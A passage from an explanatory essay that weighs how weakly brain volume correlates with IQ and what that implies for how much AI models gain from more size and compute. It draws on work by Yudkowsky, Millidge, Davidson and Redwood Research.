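A species' brain should stop growing when this gain equals the harm from the extra tissue, such as less energy for the immune system. Suppose that 1 percent more brain reduces the number of an individual's surviving offspring by 0.2 percent. The table shows three invented species that would all stop at the same brain size.

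| IQ points gained from 1% more brain | Extra offspring per IQ point | Extra offspring from 1% more brain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.04 | 5% | 0.2% |

The cognitive return differs by a factor of 100 between the top and bottom rows, but nobody could discover this from brain size. An AI developer needs to know only the cognitive return. Yudkowsky uses von Neumann, who had one child, as an example of how weakly ability can be related to number of offspring.

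The growth of our ancestors' brains gives a little more information. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20 percent. If more thinking would bring no benefit, or more tissue would hardly improve thinking, the brain should shrink and save the energy. Human brains instead grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky concludes that during this growth, more thinking brought substantial benefits and more tissue substantially improved thinking. He also concludes that better algorithms made extra tissue more worthwhile.

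It is reasonable to conclude that both returns were well above zero, but harder to show that they rose. Brains would also have grown if food had become easier to get, because the extra tissue would have been easier to feed. Yudkowsky also warns that we can learn almost nothing from the fourfold increase about enlarging a brain whose algorithms stay the same. He thinks that if enlargement alone could turn an *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, into a human, evolution would have done it much faster, since organ size can change quickly under strong selection.

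Human brains seem to have stopped growing larger more recently. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and many mothers survive giving birth to babies with larger-than-average heads. Yudkowsky infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong lately. Extra brain tissue may have stopped adding much cognitive ability, or extra ability may have stopped leading to more children. Only the first explanation would be a reason to doubt that larger machines would be much more intelligent.

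He rejects the pessimistic view that intelligence always requires exponentially more hardware, because five million years of evolution from *Australopithecus* combined better algorithms with a brain a few times larger, not a hundred times. But he gives no figure for the return to brain size, which he describes as "a kind of cognitive investment about which I think I know relatively little".

### Why people differ so much

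In *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that an AI model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls slowly as the model grows. The relationship is a power law, so multiplying the model's size by a given factor always reduces the loss by about the same proportion. If the loss were proportional to size to the power of −0.1 (an exponent chosen for illustration), doubling the model's size would reduce its loss by 7 percent. Enlarging it by 9 percent, the typical difference in brain volume between people, would reduce the loss by less than 1 percent.

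If brains follow similar laws, people should be almost equal in ability. Yet Millidge thinks that people with IQs three standard deviations above the mean produce most intellectual advances, while those three standard deviations below it struggle with simple intellectual tasks. He offers four explanations but isn't confident in any of them.

One possible explanation is that tiny reductions in a predictor's loss make many more tasks solvable. Human brains may be at a point where a slightly better predictor can do far more. This could explain why brain size matters as much as it does, but it can't explain most of the human range in intelligence. At 0.4 IQ points per 1 percent difference in brain volume, the middle 95 percent of brain volumes covers about 14 IQ points, whereas the middle 95 percent of IQs covers about 60.

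Millidge adds that the number of solvable tasks might grow just fast enough to cancel the diminishing reductions in loss, and so rise linearly with size. If IQ also rose linearly, doubling the brain's size would add 40 points, instead of the 28 on a logarithmic curve. The human data can't yet distinguish a linear relationship from a logarithmic one.

Another possibility, which Millidge suggests, is that human differences in intelligence are tiny and look large only because people pay attention to tasks that some can do and others can't, and ignore the vast number that everyone or no one can do. The slope can't be used to test this because IQ measures only standing relative to other people. But if Millidge is right, even a gain of 90 IQ points may be a small step on a more objective scale. He doubts that this is the full explanation, because the ability to make technological advances seems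 objectively important.

Millidge also suggests that differences in IQ come mainly from harmful mutations, which might make signals in the brain noisier. This explanation fits the slope best. At a correlation of 0.24, the standard deviation in IQ due to causes other than brain size is about four times that due to size. A brain free of such mutations might therefore be much more intelligent than any actual person's without being larger. Forecasters who treat human performance as the limit for a brain's worth of computing would then underestimate what that much computing can achieve.

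Millidge's last explanation is that people's brains differ in architecture, so that some people gain more than others from the same amount of extra tissue. If so, scores should be more spread out among people with large brains. Suppose each person's IQ rose in a straight line with the logarithm of brain volume, with slopes that differed between people, and all the lines met at a tenth of the average volume. The spread of scores would then be about 17 percent wider among people with brains 18 percent above average than among those with brains 18 percent below. Researchers could detect that difference in a cohort as large as UK Biobank. Millidge considers large differences in architecture unlikely, partly because brain scans should have revealed them.

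In the comments, readers proposed smaller differences that resemble the settings of a training run, such as how quickly connections change with experience. Millidge agreed that these would explain a smooth range of IQs better than differences in architecture would. Another reader argued that human brains are poor data for a scaling law because no two people's brains differ in size alone, whereas AI researchers can enlarge a model without changing anything else. Species averages smooth out these other differences, so size may predict ability well between species and poorly between people.

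The puzzle arises only if brain size produces most of the differences in intelligence between people, and the slope is too small for that. Millidge himself treats the correlation as a sign that size accounts for some of the variation, but far from most of it. He favours explaining the differences by a combination of harmful mutations and many tasks becoming solvable at once, and thinks the differences are somewhat exaggerated.

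One commenter rejected the assumption that brains obey the scaling laws of AI models. Millidge replied that he relied mainly on the work of Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who has counted neurons in many species. Her counts are good evidence of how the number of neurons grows with brain size, but they don't measure how ability grows with the number of neurons.

### Turning brain volume into model size

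Tom Davidson made the most detailed use of the correlation in his *Takeoff speeds report* for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated how much more computation it would take to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks in the economy than to train one that can do 20 percent of them. One of his several methods was to compare people with larger and smaller brains. He credits most of the reasoning to Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher.

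Davidson concludes from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10 percent increase in brain volume might add about 4.5 IQ points. At that rate, a tenfold increase, which takes about 24 successive increases of 10 percent, would add roughly 110 points (24 × 4.5). This calculation treats IQ as rising with the logarithm of brain volume, at a rate that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 if brain volume has a standard deviation of 9 percent.

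Davidson then assumes that a brain's computing power is proportional to its volume, since the numbers of neurons and synapses increase roughly in proportion to volume across primates. But he calculates from Pakkenberg and Gundersen's counts that, within humans, 10 percent more volume comes with only 7.7 percent more neurons. A 10 percent increase in computing power would therefore require about 13 percent more volume and add 5.8 points. He leaves out this adjustment to be cautious.

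Davidson then assumes that making an AI model 10 percent larger has the same effect on IQ as giving a brain 10 percent more computing power. Making a model ten times larger would therefore add 110 IQ points, enough to raise it from 45 to 155. He guesses that an AI with this gain would go from being able to do less than 20 percent of economic tasks to nearly all of them.

The compute needed to train the larger model depends on how much data it gets. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which Davidson uses, a model ten times larger should train on ten times as much data, and each piece of data takes ten times as much compute to process. Training compute therefore rises with the square of model size, which is a hundredfold increase in this case. But people with larger brains don't get more years of experience. If a person's lifetime of learning is the right comparison for training, a brain ten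 times larger uses only ten times as much compute.

Davidson points out a serious problem with the whole comparison, which is that AI may automate some tasks long before others. A calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do. After allowing for this, he thinks the evidence from human brains suggests a 100- to 1,000-fold gap in compute. He gives this evidence a weight of 3 out of 5, and his overall estimate is about 10,000-fold. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds*, list the effect of brain size in humans and animals among the reasons to think the gap is small.

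Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* presents a looser version of the argument: judging by their brains, more and less intelligent people differ in computing power by less than a factor of ten, so a small increase in compute might take AI across the whole human range. The post also expresses doubt about the comparison, because AI can already do things that less able people can't.

The deeper problem with this version is that it attributes the whole IQ gap to brain size. With a correlation of 0.24, people with IQs of 70 and 130 differ in brain volume by only about 9 percent on average. If that difference caused the whole 60-point gap, a tenfold larger brain would gain more than 1,600 points. Most of the gap has other causes, so it doesn't measure the effect of size. At 0.4 points per 1 percent on a logarithmic curve, gaining 60 points through size alone would take a brain about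 4.5 times as large. Davidson avoids this mistake because he starts from the slope of IQ on brain volume.

### Brain slopes and AI results

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses similar arithmetic. With a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 12 percent for brain volume, a tenfold increase in volume is about 20 standard deviations and adds 6 standard deviations of IQ, or 90 points. With a standard deviation of 9 percent, the same correlation would give about 115 points.

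The table gives the gain from ten times as much training compute under both assumptions about data. Each row follows a logarithmic curve.

| Slope | IQ points if compute rises in proportion to size | IQ points if compute rises with the square of size |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.24 (0.4 points per 1%) | 92 | 46 |
| Best guess for the causal part (0.3 points per 1%) | 69 | 35 |
| Davidson | 110 | 55 |
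| Redwood Research | 90 | 45 |

Results from AI models give a lower figure. Redwood Research compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023), on exams with known human scores. GPT-4 did better by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT (a university admissions test), 1.2 on the LSAT (a law school admissions test), and 1.9 on a calculus exam. It had roughly 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing. Overall, Redwood Research estimates a gain of a little more than one standard deviation, or about 15 to 18 IQ points, for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

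The rate also depends on the task. The same essay's estimate from the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, is 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Since the rates for exams and Go differ, there is no reason to expect a single rate between compute and IQ.

A rough estimate from 2026 is higher than the one from the exams, at about 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase in effective training compute, with a range of 25 to 100. It equates the increase in compute that takes AI models from mostly wrong to mostly right answers with the increase in IQ that does the same for people. AI models typically go from 10 to 90 percent correct on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, as effective compute rises about tenfold. For people, the chance of solving a typical IQ question rises from 10 to 90 percent over about 50 IQ points.

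Critics objected that the shape of a benchmark's curve reflects its design. Researchers don't release benchmarks that models have already mastered, and they often include hard questions so the benchmark stays useful longer. If they chose a wider range of questions, so that going from 10 to 90 percent took a hundredfold increase, the estimate would fall to 25 points for the same models.

Critics also objected that some small models seem too capable for the estimate to be right. Developers train these models to imitate larger ones, a process called distillation, and critics found the gap in ability much smaller than 50 points per tenfold increase would suggest. However, distillation makes training more efficient, so comparing sizes alone may understate the compute the small models needed.

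AI models' scores on unpublished IQ tests have risen more slowly, by about 15 to 20 points a year, while effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. This rate is closer to the exam results than to 50 points. The scores may understate progress, because a model that is excellent at some kinds of question and poor at others will take longer to improve its total score.

Comparing the 50 points with the 46 in the table is a very weak test of whether brains and machines follow the same law. The 46 assumes that compute rises with the square of size. If compute rises in proportion to size, the figure is 92, which is also within the range of 25 to 100, so either result would have counted as agreement.

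The two figures also measure different things, because the human slope compares people with about the same amount of experience, while the AI estimate includes the effects of more data and better algorithms. The 92-point figure also depends on the logarithmic curve. A straight line with the same slope at the average volume would add 360 points for a brain ten times that volume.

### The pessimistic argument

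Written out in full, an argument from the weak correlation to weak returns for machines would have these steps:

1. People with larger brains score only slightly higher on intelligence tests.
2. Much larger brains would therefore be only slightly more intelligent.
3. Machines respond to extra size in the same way as brains.
4. Making machines larger will therefore add little to their ability.

None of the writers discussed here defends the argument in this bare form. Pietschnig and colleagues draw no conclusion about machines from their doubts about neuron number. The closest view is the "intelligence fizzle" that Yudkowsky describes, in which each equal gain in performance requires exponentially more computing. Its premise comes from computer science rather than from evidence about human brains. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended the fizzle seriously and at length, though he admitted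 that people who expect nothing interesting to happen have little reason to write papers about it.

The second step fails because a weak correlation is compatible with a steep slope. Even if returns were logarithmic, the conclusion would not follow. Equal gains would require exponentially more size, but a tenfold increase would still add 92 points at the ordinary slope. According to Davidson's slides, effective compute for the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year over the previous decade. While inputs grow that fast, logarithmic returns produce steady progress. Progress would fizzle only if the gains became too small to justify the cost, or if compute stopped growing.

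### The optimistic argument

The argument for large returns has people who make it. In Davidson's version, it goes like this:

1. A brain that is 10 percent larger goes with about 4.5 more IQ points.
2. The extra size causes the extra points.
3. Each further increase of 10 percent adds the same number of points, up to ten times the normal size.
4. Making an AI model 10 percent larger has the same effect.
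5. A tenfold larger model therefore gains about 110 points.

Davidson uses the correlation for one rough estimate among several. An essay from Redwood Research gives a similar calculation little weight, though the calculation raises the essay's overall estimate somewhat. Carl, a commenter on Econlib, argues more simply that traits such as brain size and neuron number vary among people and affect their intelligence, so pushing those traits far beyond the human range should produce superhuman intelligence. This argument doesn't require an estimate of how much intelligence rises with brain size. Muehlhauser and Salamon claim only that larger brains go with higher intelligence, without saying by how much.

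The first step is about right. The second is probably too generous, because some of the association has other causes. Using the best guess for the causal part reduces 110 points to 69. Redwood Research adds that harmful mutations may both shrink the brain and make it work worse, which would also make the slope too steep. The third step extrapolates far beyond any brain researchers have tested, and larger brains have wiring problems that might make returns fall faster than they do on the logarithmic curve.

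The step from brains to machines could fail even if the earlier steps hold. Some differences between the two favour machines. Developers can give a larger model more data, whereas a person with a larger brain doesn't get a longer childhood to learn in. Davidson adds that developers could adjust the algorithms slightly to suit the new size, and that a larger model can do more calculations in sequence. Both are reasons the human slope might understate what a machine gains.

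Other differences between brains and AI models make the slope a poor guide in either direction. A larger brain has more neurons, synapses and white matter, and nobody knows which of these corresponds to a model's size. AI models also have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people, so a gain of 110 IQ points may not describe any real change in a model.

A more basic reason to distrust a fixed exchange rate, according to Yudkowsky, is that the value of hardware changes whenever algorithms improve. He compares this to a million-dollar innovation that makes every process in a company 1 percent better, which is a terrible investment for a company worth 10 million dollars but an excellent one for a company worth a billion. Better algorithms and larger computers likewise make each other more valuable. The slope for human brains therefore gives, at most, the return to size with the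 algorithms human brains use.

Both arguments assume that findings about human brains apply to machines. A critic who says that AI models are too unlike brains for the human slope to apply can object to Davidson's 110 points, but cannot then also cite the weak correlation as a reason to expect little from larger models.

AI developers can test the returns to model size directly by training the same design at several sizes, which nobody can do with people. Redwood Research therefore trusts the record of AI progress more than the correlation in humans, though it expects returns to move closer to those of the human brain once AI is well beyond human ability.
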